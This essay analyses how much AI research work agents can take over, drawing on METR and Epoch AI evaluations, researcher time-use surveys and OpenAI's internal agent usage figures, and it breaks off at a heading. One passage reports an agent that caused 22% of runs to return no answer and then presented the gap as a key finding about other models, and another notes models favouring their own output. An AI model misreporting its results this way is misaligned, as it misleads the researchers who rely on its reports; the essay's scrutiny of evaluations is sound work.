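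Automatic tests check only what their authors thought to test, so METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared them with human review of the same work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects, which had taken experienced developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's reviewers then read the code as a project maintainer would and judged that none of it was ready to be merged into the project. The code often did the main job but lacked documentation or its own tests, or broke the project's style rules.

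The choice of grading matters a great deal for estimates of how much work agents could take over. The tests suggest 38% of the tasks and the reviewers suggest none. Both figures miss the value of unfinished work. METR estimated that a developer would need another 26 minutes, on average, to get the passing code ready, or about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. If each success saves the other two-thirds, the agent saves about 25% of the hours across all the tasks:

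0.38 × 2/3 ≈ 0.25

Reading the agent's code and working out which attempts to keep would reduce the saving. The 25% is a rough illustration because it comes from 18 tasks and one model, but it is a better kind of estimate than either pass rate.

METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs the projects' tests on their code. People can solve most of these problems in under an hour. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes written by agents, mixed with changes by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers rejected some of the human changes too. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

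The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR warns against treating the rejections as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only ten minutes of repairs.

The standard for merging code is also stricter than the one much research code has to meet. A script that plots one result and is never used again doesn't need documentation. Its result does need to be correct, and a test suite may not check that. An experiment can run without errors and produce a complete table of results but still support the wrong conclusion.

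### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on work its employees do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, began this effort in February 2026 by trying to automate his own job, but the AI failed every task. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

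Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, using the rubric items they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, with an average score of 65%. Neither model could automate any of the tasks, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

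The November test included the two newest leading models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. That index is built mostly from tasks with clear answers, and it evidently does not reflect a large difference in how well the two models do Epoch's work.

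The models failed at research tasks mostly because of poor judgment. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias can't reliably choose the best of its own attempts, so a person still has to review them.

One failure from October shows why an automatic check would not have been enough. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models, and it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and whether the report matched the data could have passed this work. A researcher who relied on the report might have spent weeks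 following up a false finding.

Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the other tasks, with agents doing better at coding and data analysis with clear instructions than at picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's graphics to learn from but crowded too much information into its own, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. In research planning, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

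The employee standard is more demanding than METR's human times because an employee knows what Epoch has published, who reads it and what the editor will object to, whereas METR times contractors who are new to the task. In the November test, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, but not an employee's. Giving agents more of the organization's background knowledge may therefore close some of the gap, even if their general ability doesn't improve. An employer deciding whether to hand a task to an agent today still has to use the employee standard.

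### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues also measured horizons on a longer task suite, added tasks that can't be scored automatically. In one of them, agents designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This task is close to the researchers' own work. A good design has to measure something important, resist cheating and be practical to build, and it might take months of use to learn whether it does all three.

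METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. However, METR had placed models' designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

A design can be above the bar and still not be useful, possibly because building an evaluation takes far longer than thinking of one. A research group needs only a few of the best ideas, so a competent but unremarkable proposal has little value to it, while a data-cleaning script of the same quality saves someone an afternoon.

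Moving from clearly below to borderline in one year is fast, and is evidence against the idea that agents are stuck on this kind of work. We can't calculate a growth rate from it, because the labels don't measure how far apart the levels are. The next step, to designs that METR would build, could take six months or several years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish.

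In METR's other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already tested Opus 5.5 on this skill in September, using the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). It covers questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. The dataset's creators think people can still agree on whether a particular objection to a particular position is good.

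The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short positions. Experts rate each critique between 0 and 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position (centrality), how well the attack succeeds (strength) and whether its claims are true (correctness), and also give it an overall score. Rating a short critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

In one position, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since anyone who says that all her beliefs are true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. Three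 experts gave the weak critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and the better one between 0.95 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell for the weak critique. It gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, where the main rater had given 0 for both. One way to score a model is to add up such differences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the weights for critiques that the human rater found reasonably clear, where Δ is the gap between the model's rating and the person's:

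loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

The last two scales measure how much of the critique is irrelevant and whether it sticks to one objection. Opus 4 and the main rater both gave the weak critique 1 for centrality, so the errors on strength and correctness add 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 to the loss. The largest possible loss is 1, and a wrong overall score could add up to another 0.5.

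Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025 and found that models that were stronger overall were also better at rating arguments. Letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, although the same kind of reasoning had brought rapid gains in coding and mathematics. Opus 4's answer about Aunt Dahlia had several paragraphs of analysis, but they mostly elaborated on the mistake.

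Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score depends largely on how well it agrees with her. This weakens the comparison with people, because the other raters include her co-authors, who discussed large disagreements with her. They probably share some of her views about what makes an argument good, and a skilled philosopher from another tradition might agree with her less often. The Aunt Dahlia case is a plain error of logic, but in closer cases it is harder to tell whether a model that disagrees with her has worse judgment or different taste.

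### Length or ease of checking?

The table compares the tests for which the human time is known.

| Work | Human time | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a short argument | 5 to 15 minutes | Agreement with an expert | Below people (2026) |
| Open-source code changes | 1.3 hours | Automatic tests | 38% pass (2025) |
| The same code changes | 1.3 hours | Review of the whole result | None ready to merge (2025) |
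| RE-Bench problems | 8 hours | Automatic score | METR's suite, which includes them, nearly saturated (2026) |
| Replicating a paper | 48 hours | Rubric, graded mostly by a model | 27%, against 41% for people (2025) |

If length were the main cause of failure, agents should do best in the top row. On METR's curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and β = 0.8 would succeed on about 99% of ten-minute tasks. Rating an argument has no pass mark, so we can't compare that figure directly with the models' scores. Still, if length were the main cause, it would be surprising for such an agent to do worse than people at a ten-minute job.

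The two code studies are stronger evidence because they grade the same code by two different standards, so task length can't explain a fall from 38% to zero. The fall could still come from the review being stricter, since a demanding automatic test would also fail more code. The studies do establish that automatic tests overstate success rates for work that has to satisfy a person.

Among tasks that a program can score, agents fail more often at longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian found this for METR's tasks above half an hour, and agents completed almost none of the longest jobs in *OSWORLD 2.0*. But agents also often failed at *OSWORLD 2.0* jobs that people found easy. The kind of work can matter more than its length in other fields too. For example, METR cites a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world.

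Across research work, ease of checking therefore seems to predict failure better than length does. Among tasks that are easy to check, length also seems to be a good predictor. The two are hard to separate completely because long research tasks also tend to be harder to check. A cleaner test would have the same experts grade agents' work on short and long versions of both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks.

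Checking may matter so much because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts with a quick and reliable score for each. Such scores are available for coding and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. If this is the main cause, the gap should last until developers find good training signals for judgment. If the main cause is instead that models lack background knowledge, better access to an organization's documents and past decisions could narrow the gap much sooner.

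The difference is large enough to change estimates of how much research agents could do. Take the team that spends 80% of its hours on 4-hour tasks and 20% on 200-hour investigations. METR's curve implied that a 40-hour agent would complete about 73% of its work. Now suppose that half of the hours in 4-hour tasks go to hard-to-verify work, where the agent succeeds only 20% of the time. The total falls to about 47%:

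0.4 × 86% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 22% ≈ 47%

The 20% is invented, because none of these tests gives a success rate for short judgment tasks in research. But the whole drop comes from tasks that would count as short under a 4-hour limit.

### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's main suite, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. This makes agents look better at research than they are. Benchmark designers don't ask agents to decide whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, unless they can set up the task so that one answer is known to be correct.

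Another kind of selection makes agents look worse. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do within one or two years. Work that agents can already do has little value in a benchmark, however many hours people spend on it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it had kept the task, average scores would probably have been higher.

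The two biases don't necessarily cancel. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week looks like this:

| Work | Hours | Agent's success rate | In the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine charts and scripts | 8 | 95% | No, already solved |
| Bounded coding and experiments | 16 | 70% | Yes |
| Designing studies and judging results | 16 | 10% | No, too hard to score |

The agent scores 70% on the benchmark but can do only 20.4 of the 40 hours, or 51%. If another researcher spends 24 hours on routine work and 8 on each of the other two kinds, the agent can do 73% of the week, so the benchmark score is slightly too low. Adding more tasks of the middle kind would make the 70% more precise but no closer to 51% or 73%.

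## How researchers spend their hours

Whether an agent could do 51% or 73% of a real researcher's week depends on how many hours go to each kind of work. Few studies have examined this, especially in AI research. Most divide the week by activity, such as coding or reading, without recording how long each task took.

### AI researchers

The most detailed account is *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which draws on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. The others worked on areas such as new model designs and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Six mainly did technical work, and two mainly managed other people.

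All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these took little dedicated time. One said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. Planning is hard to time, though, because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments.

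The split also depended on the person's role. Senior researchers did less engineering as they moved into management. Only two people described running experiments as substantial work in itself, and one of them kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them.

Owen also showed the participants two tasks that AI agents might one day do. In the first, an agent would replace a component of a language model with one that needs less computation, then retrain and test the model. In the second, it would fix a timing error in code for graphics chips. Both tasks are bounded and have a stated result. Based on how some participants described their work, Owen concluded that agents able to do such tasks might automate half of researchers' current hours.

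This is the closest that AI researchers' own accounts come to a short-horizon share, but it is weak evidence. Owen inferred the figure from what some of the eight participants said, and nobody timed any work. The figure also holds only if an agent able to fix the example bug could fix most of the bugs that researchers meet. Sceptical participants objected that the example had a clear error that anyone could reproduce. In real projects, reproducing an error can take much of the time.

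The participants disagreed widely about how far automation would go by 2029. One thought a productivity gain of 20% to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two expected agents to carry out whole experiments from plain-language descriptions. Those two now look closer to the truth, since researchers at OpenAI routinely run several agents at once.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, treats how researchers spend their time as an input to research, along with their use of agents and the cost of agents relative to human labor. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at the company ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. At the busiest point of a typical day, over two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at once.

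These 46 hours are agent runtime, and some of the work may not have been useful, but they make a researcher's diary harder to interpret. For example, the duplicate-document experiment would take a skilled newcomer six hours. A researcher who gives it to an agent might spend 20 minutes on instructions and 40 minutes checking the result. The diary would show one hour of "working with agents" and leave out five hours of short-horizon work.

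OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what agents are worth to them. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This doesn't show that agents do 40% of the team's hours, because a team might value agents that highly for removing a bottleneck or for making long projects feasible that the team would otherwise never start.

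### Scientists in other fields

Surveys of other scientists have larger samples but are no better at recording task lengths. *A Week in a Scientist's Life*, an undated feature in the magazine The Scientist, reports a survey of its readers' working hours. The 347 respondents worked an average of 52 hours a week, with a range from 30 to 95, and spent more than half of that time performing experiments, writing and reading.

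The same survey suggests that the split can change within a career. Thirty-seven percent of respondents said they spent more time planning experiments than they had five years earlier, and 55% said they spent less time doing them. The magazine wondered whether graduate students were making up the difference. If so, the students were doing the same work instead, and a survey that reaches mainly senior scientists would miss many of the hours behind their results.

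In a larger survey, published in September 2026 in *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how much time AI saved them. Their estimates averaged nearly seven hours a week, or about 13% of a 52-hour week. Such estimates are uncertain because it is hard to know how long the work would have taken without AI.

The scientists mostly put the saved time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as physical experiments and validation. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

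The short-horizon share can therefore change just because researchers use AI. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week contains five six-hour experiments and 10 hours of work on a long investigation. If tasks of up to 16 hours count as short, 75% of the week goes to short tasks. Agents then take over all but one hour of the researcher's work on each experiment, which frees 25 hours.

If the researcher spends the freed time on the long investigation, the short-horizon share of her hours falls to 12.5%. If she uses it to run 25 more experiments, the share stays at 75%. The growing backlogs suggest that many scientists would like to test more ideas but are limited by something other than their own time. In AI research, the limit is often computing power for training runs.

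An estimate of how much research AI could take over is better based on the hours the work would take without AI. Otherwise, the estimate falls as agents improve, because people spend less time on the tasks agents do well.

### What people use AI for

Records of AI use have much larger samples than time surveys, but they count messages rather than hours. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analyzed over half a million research messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. A Chinese news report on the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), puts reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%.

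The number of messages scientists send to an AI is a poor measure of how they spend their hours. A scientist might send ten messages about the wording of an abstract but only one to start a long data analysis, and a day at the laboratory bench may produce none. Messages also don't correspond one-to-one with tasks, since scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests.

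Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) provides some evidence that AI use follows working time. In the June 2024 survey it describes, 6,215 researchers at two large German research organizations used AI more for the tasks on which they spent the most time. This supports a rough ranking of activities, but we can't turn the ranking into hours.

The results also depend on what researchers count. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, writing code was the most common use of AI, and only a third of AI users had ever used it to draft prose. Among the ChatGPT users, writing was one of the two largest activities. The difference is probably partly due to the fields, and partly to the survey counting people while the ChatGPT study counted messages. "Writing" in the ChatGPT study may also include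 editing, which was a common use of AI among the social scientists.

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8 AI researchers and engineers, 2024 | Interviews | Engineering and debugging take much time, planning little |
| The Rundown AI, on OpenAI | OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Company usage figures | 46 hours of agent runtime per researcher per day |
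| The Scientist | 347 readers, undated | Survey | Experiments, writing and reading take over half of a 52-hour week |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 637 US and UK scientists, 2026 | Survey | AI saves nearly 7 hours a week |
| Liao and colleagues | 1,819 academic scientists, 2026 | ChatGPT logs | Reading and writing make up over half of messages |
| Max Planck Society | 6,215 German researchers, 2024 | Survey | More AI use on the most time-consuming tasks |

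Only the interviews and the magazine's survey cover how researchers divide their own hours. Neither gives a full percentage breakdown or records the length of any task.

### Why an activity is not a task length

Even a perfect breakdown of researchers' hours by activity would leave the short-horizon share almost entirely unknown. Suppose two researchers each spend 20 hours a week coding. One makes 40 half-hour fixes a week, and the other is building a data-processing system that takes 240 hours over three months. An activity survey would record the same hours for both, but if a short task is one that takes at most 4 hours, all of the first researcher's coding is short and none of the second's is.

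To get from activities to the share, an analyst needs two numbers for each activity:

short-horizon share = sum over activities of (activity's share of hours × fraction of those hours in short tasks)

Time surveys can show how much of researchers' time goes to each activity. No study described here measures the share of each activity's hours spent on short tasks, which matters just as much. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and between 30% and 90% of coding hours go to short tasks, then short coding tasks alone make up between 15% and 45% of the researcher's time.

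AI usage logs sometimes include estimated task lengths, but companies may report the share of users instead of the share of hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users asked Codex, its coding agent, for something that would take a person over an hour. That figure would include a user who made 99 ten-minute requests and one two-hour request, even though the two-hour request would be only 11% of the 18.5 hours of work requested.

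Tasks also lack clear boundaries in ordinary research. Owen found that the stages of research contain smaller versions of one another. For example, a researcher who runs into a bug while testing a new model design forms a hypothesis about its cause and designs a small experiment to check it. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method.

If each round takes three hours, the five rounds could count as five short tasks or one 15-hour task. If short tasks are those under 4 hours, this choice determines whether all 15 hours count as short work or none do. With a 16-hour limit, they all count either way. One way to decide is to ask whether a newcomer could do the fourth round with a page of notes on the first three. If the newcomer would have to repeat most of the earlier work to understand the problem, the rounds are one task.

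Some research tasks are harder to separate from the rest of a project than they look. One of Owen's participants doubted that research would gain much from automating the coding, because writing something new yourself forces you to notice every decision, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. On this view, a six-hour coding task produces both the code and some of the understanding that the next month of work depends on. An agent can write the code in 40 minutes, but the researcher may then need hours to study it. It is unclear how often this happens, but it probably matters more for new methods than for routine data processing.

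### How interruptions hide long problems

Researchers rarely finish long tasks in one sitting. They stop for meetings, meals and messages, and at the end of the day. A diary or software log may record each sitting as a separate task.

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a week on separate one-hour jobs and 30 hours on one difficult problem. Interruptions break the 30 hours into 20 sittings of 90 minutes. If an analyst counts each sitting as a task, and any task of up to 4 hours as short, 100% of the week will be classified as short tasks. Only the one-hour jobs, which took 25% of the week, should be.

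The mistake gets worse with higher limits. Hardly anyone works for 16 hours without a break, so with a 16-hour limit a log of sittings would give a share of nearly 100% for any researcher, even one who had spent two years on a single proof.

Interruptions also add time. If the researcher needs 10 minutes to get back into the problem after each of 19 breaks, that adds about three hours, so someone working without interruptions could have solved it in 27. But treating the problem as 30 hours long instead of 27 is a small error compared with counting all 30 hours as short tasks.

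Timesheets organized by project can instead make short tasks look like long ones. Forty hours logged under "data pipeline" could be one difficult redesign or 20 unrelated two-hour fixes. An analyst who treated each project heading as one task would find almost no short work.

Waiting also makes task length harder to measure. A researcher might check a training run 24 times over three days, for five minutes each time. This would count as 24 tasks if each check were logged separately, or as a three-day task by the calendar. In human working time, it is a single two-hour task, probably with a clear result, because the run either finished properly or didn't.

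### Which research work is plausibly short

Some research tasks are probably short by any reasonable standard, such as plotting a result, writing a script for a small experiment, fixing an error that somebody has seen before, checking the logs of a training run and editing a paragraph. A researcher can usually say in advance what the result should be and check it soon afterwards. The AI researchers Owen interviewed all expected coding and debugging to be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or analyzing results.

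The work that is hardest to fit into short tasks includes building large software systems, following one unexplained result through many experiments, and developing a new method when nobody knows whether it will work. Choosing a research direction is harder to classify, but if Owen's participants are right, it takes so few hours that counting it as short or long would hardly change the share of hours spent on short tasks.

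For several large activities, the data don't settle the matter:

- Debugging can take ten minutes or several weeks, and the person often can't tell which at the start.
- Making code faster has a measurable goal, but it can require knowledge of a large system or even of how a chip works. One participant had to work out undocumented details of the hardware.
- Reading one paper is a short task, while deciding what a whole literature implies for a project is much longer.
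- Analyzing an experiment can mean filling in a table or working out why the model behaved strangely.

Debugging is the most important of these for AI research, since everyone Owen interviewed described it as time-consuming. The time each bug takes could also vary widely. If a researcher fixes 19 bugs in half an hour each and spends 40 hours on the twentieth, the half-hour fixes make up 95% of the bugs but only 19% of the debugging time.

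Meetings raise a different problem because they are short but often aren't tasks with a result. If a 40-hour week contains 8 hours of meetings and 16 hours of short tasks, the short-horizon share is 40% of all hours, or 50% if the analyst excludes meetings. Six of Owen's eight participants stressed communication within projects, so whether to count meetings could matter.

In the survey of social scientists, people who used coding agents had started about 10% more empirical projects over six months than comparable colleagues and posted about 75% more working papers, but they hadn't submitted more papers to journals. Agents may help more with drafting a paper than with perfecting it, perhaps because drafting involves more bounded tasks. However, Anthropic points out that the agents were new, that papers take a long time to reach a journal, and that early adopters may already have been more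 productive.

### How a study could measure the share directly

Owen suggested that a natural next step would be to measure how researchers spend their time. A good study would message researchers at random moments during the working day and ask what task they are on, what result would finish it and how many hours they have spent on it so far. It would then follow each task until the researcher finished or abandoned it.

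Because the messages arrive at random times, the chance of catching a task is proportional to the hours it takes, so long tasks get their proper weight. The earlier project had eight 1-hour tasks, one 12-hour task and one 80-hour task. Out of 100 random messages, about 8 would arrive during the 1-hour tasks, 12 during the 12-hour task and 80 during the 80-hour task. The fraction of messages that arrive during short tasks is therefore a direct estimate of the short-horizon share, without a complete diary.

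The study would have to keep following tasks long after the messages stopped. Two weeks contain only about 80 working hours, so no one could start and finish a 200-hour investigation in that time. If the analysts dropped unfinished tasks, they would drop mostly long ones and overstate the share of work that fits into short tasks. They would also need to include abandoned tasks, since failed attempts can take up much of a researcher's time.

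Suppose 100 researchers each answered 20 messages. The 2,000 answers would be less informative than 2,000 independent ones, because someone in the middle of a 200-hour task might name the same task all 20 times. In the worst case, the study would be only as precise as one with a single answer from each person. Even then, if the true share were 50%, the estimate would usually be within about 10 percentage points of it.

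The study could convert the answers to human completion time by giving a sample of the tasks to skilled people from outside the team and comparing the times. For work that the researchers had handed to agents, it would need both an estimate of how long a person would have taken and the time the researcher spent on instructions and checking. It should also record how each result could be checked, so that analysts could separate tasks that agents can practice on from those that need expert judgment.

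Language models could do some of the timing. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a model read transcripts of work with coding agents and estimate how long the tasks would take people. Its estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, and the correlation between the two was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be perfect). The test used only 34 samples.

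Errors of that size matter most near the limit. The model could estimate a three-hour task at anywhere from one hour to nine, so it could put the task on either side of a 4-hour limit. If the errors are random, some will cancel out over thousands of tasks. If the model consistently doubles the true time, they won't cancel out, and the correlation won't reveal the problem because doubling every estimate leaves it unchanged.

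AI companies are in the best position to run such a study, because they employ the researchers and keep the agents' logs. Anthropic already does part of the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that this measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude, Anthropic's own model. If Anthropic also grouped tasks into the longer problems they belong to and published the hours by problem length, outsiders could calculate the short-horizon share for any limit they chose.

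## Company records of research handed to AI agents

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use AI agents. The first, released on September 6, 2026, has data up to August, and the second, released on November 18, extends the main figures to October. The tasks are jobs that somebody at the company wanted done. Many involve private code that an outside contractor would never have seen, and busy researchers rather than benchmark designers write the instructions. Agents finish such jobs unaided much less often than their benchmark results would suggest.

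### How OpenAI measures success

The September data come from sessions in which members of OpenAI's research organization used coding agents. OpenAI counts all of these people as researchers, including those who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its usage data cover most but not all of their work with agents, because the tools keep changing.

OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on part of its task suite. An AI agent classifies the outcome of each session, and the success rates leave out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI also drops any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. A rate from 50 sessions would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage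 points.

The September report counts a task as a success even if the researcher had to step in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. OpenAI had also updated its method by then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

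### Success by task length

Agents' unaided success rates at least doubled between March and October, as EconoTimes and The Rundown AI both report.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months.

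We can get a rough 50% horizon by fitting METR's kind of curve to the two October rates. Suppose typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The odds of success fall from 0.85 to 0.54 as the length doubles, so 2^β is about 1.58 and β is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then

h = 2.8 × 0.85^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

The same calculation gives about 50 minutes for March. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but 2.2 hours should be a fair estimate because it is close to the lengths OpenAI measured.

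OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not come only from better agents. In principle, the change in assignments could explain all of it. Suppose that, among tasks of two to four hours, agents finished 60% of routine ones and 10% of unfamiliar ones in both March and October. If routine tasks made up 26% of requests in March and 72% in October, the overall completion rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

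A shift that large seems unlikely. OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly giving agents longer, higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each band also became more demanding, the figures understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could test this by running old and new agents on the same sample of past requests.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but that figure excludes every task that needed human direction along the way. If people still stepped in on at least half of that month's successes, agents and researchers together would have finished at least 70% of those tasks.

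The 70% is only an illustration because it combines figures from different months and methods. The difference still matters for estimating how much labor agents save. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task saves most of that time, but the November rate does not count the task as a success.

### Watching training runs and writing serving code

Success also varies widely by type of task. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The rate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

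The contrast fits benchmark results on ease of checking. Someone monitoring a training run looks for familiar signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the model's error or an unresponsive machine. The code that serves a model to users must be fast, suit particular chips and work with a large existing system, and a fault may appear only when many people use the model at once.

But the tasks may also differ in length. On the October curve, an agent would have a 79% chance of success on tasks of about 18 minutes and a 25% chance on tasks of about 12 hours. Those are plausible lengths for checking a training run and changing a serving system, respectively, so length alone might explain the difference in success rates. Comparing the two kinds of work on tasks of similar length would show whether it does.

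The 25% may also exclude work that agents finished after a researcher corrected them, so the other 75% are not necessarily failures. The summary in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) nevertheless reports that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

OpenAI sorted agents' output by type of work for its September report, using a list from Epoch AI that divides AI R&D into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than a program, so planning's small share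 is weak evidence of how many hours of planning agents save.

Better evidence of saved hours comes from a decline in researchers' requests for help at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Much of this help was probably short-horizon work, and some of the time saved is that of the colleagues who used to answer.

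### What an agent workday measures

Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. In mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The October figure was nearly twice as high, at 5.7 per researcher.

An agent workday is eight hours of agent runtime, regardless of how much the agent gets done. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure doesn't measure discoveries, successful experiments or productivity, although it sounds almost like a claim that research has become three times faster.

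An agent's runtime can be much longer or much shorter than the human work it replaces. In the duplicate-document experiment, an agent did six hours of human work in 40 minutes. At that rate, the October average of 46 agent hours a day would replace 414 human hours, and no researcher could read that many results. In contrast, an agent that watched a training run for three days would use nine agent workdays, if waiting time counts, to replace about two hours of human checking. A new model that worked twice as fast would halve the runtime while getting the same amount done.

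Spending is no better as a measure of output. OpenAI reports that the median researcher used over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices it lists for outside customers. Spending rose about fourfold while runtime less than doubled. OpenAI says the recent increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models, or changes in how models behave and in the software around them.

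In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers still criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These are only a few people's impressions, but they concern ideas and judgment, the part of research we can learn least about from runtime and spending.

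### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the work

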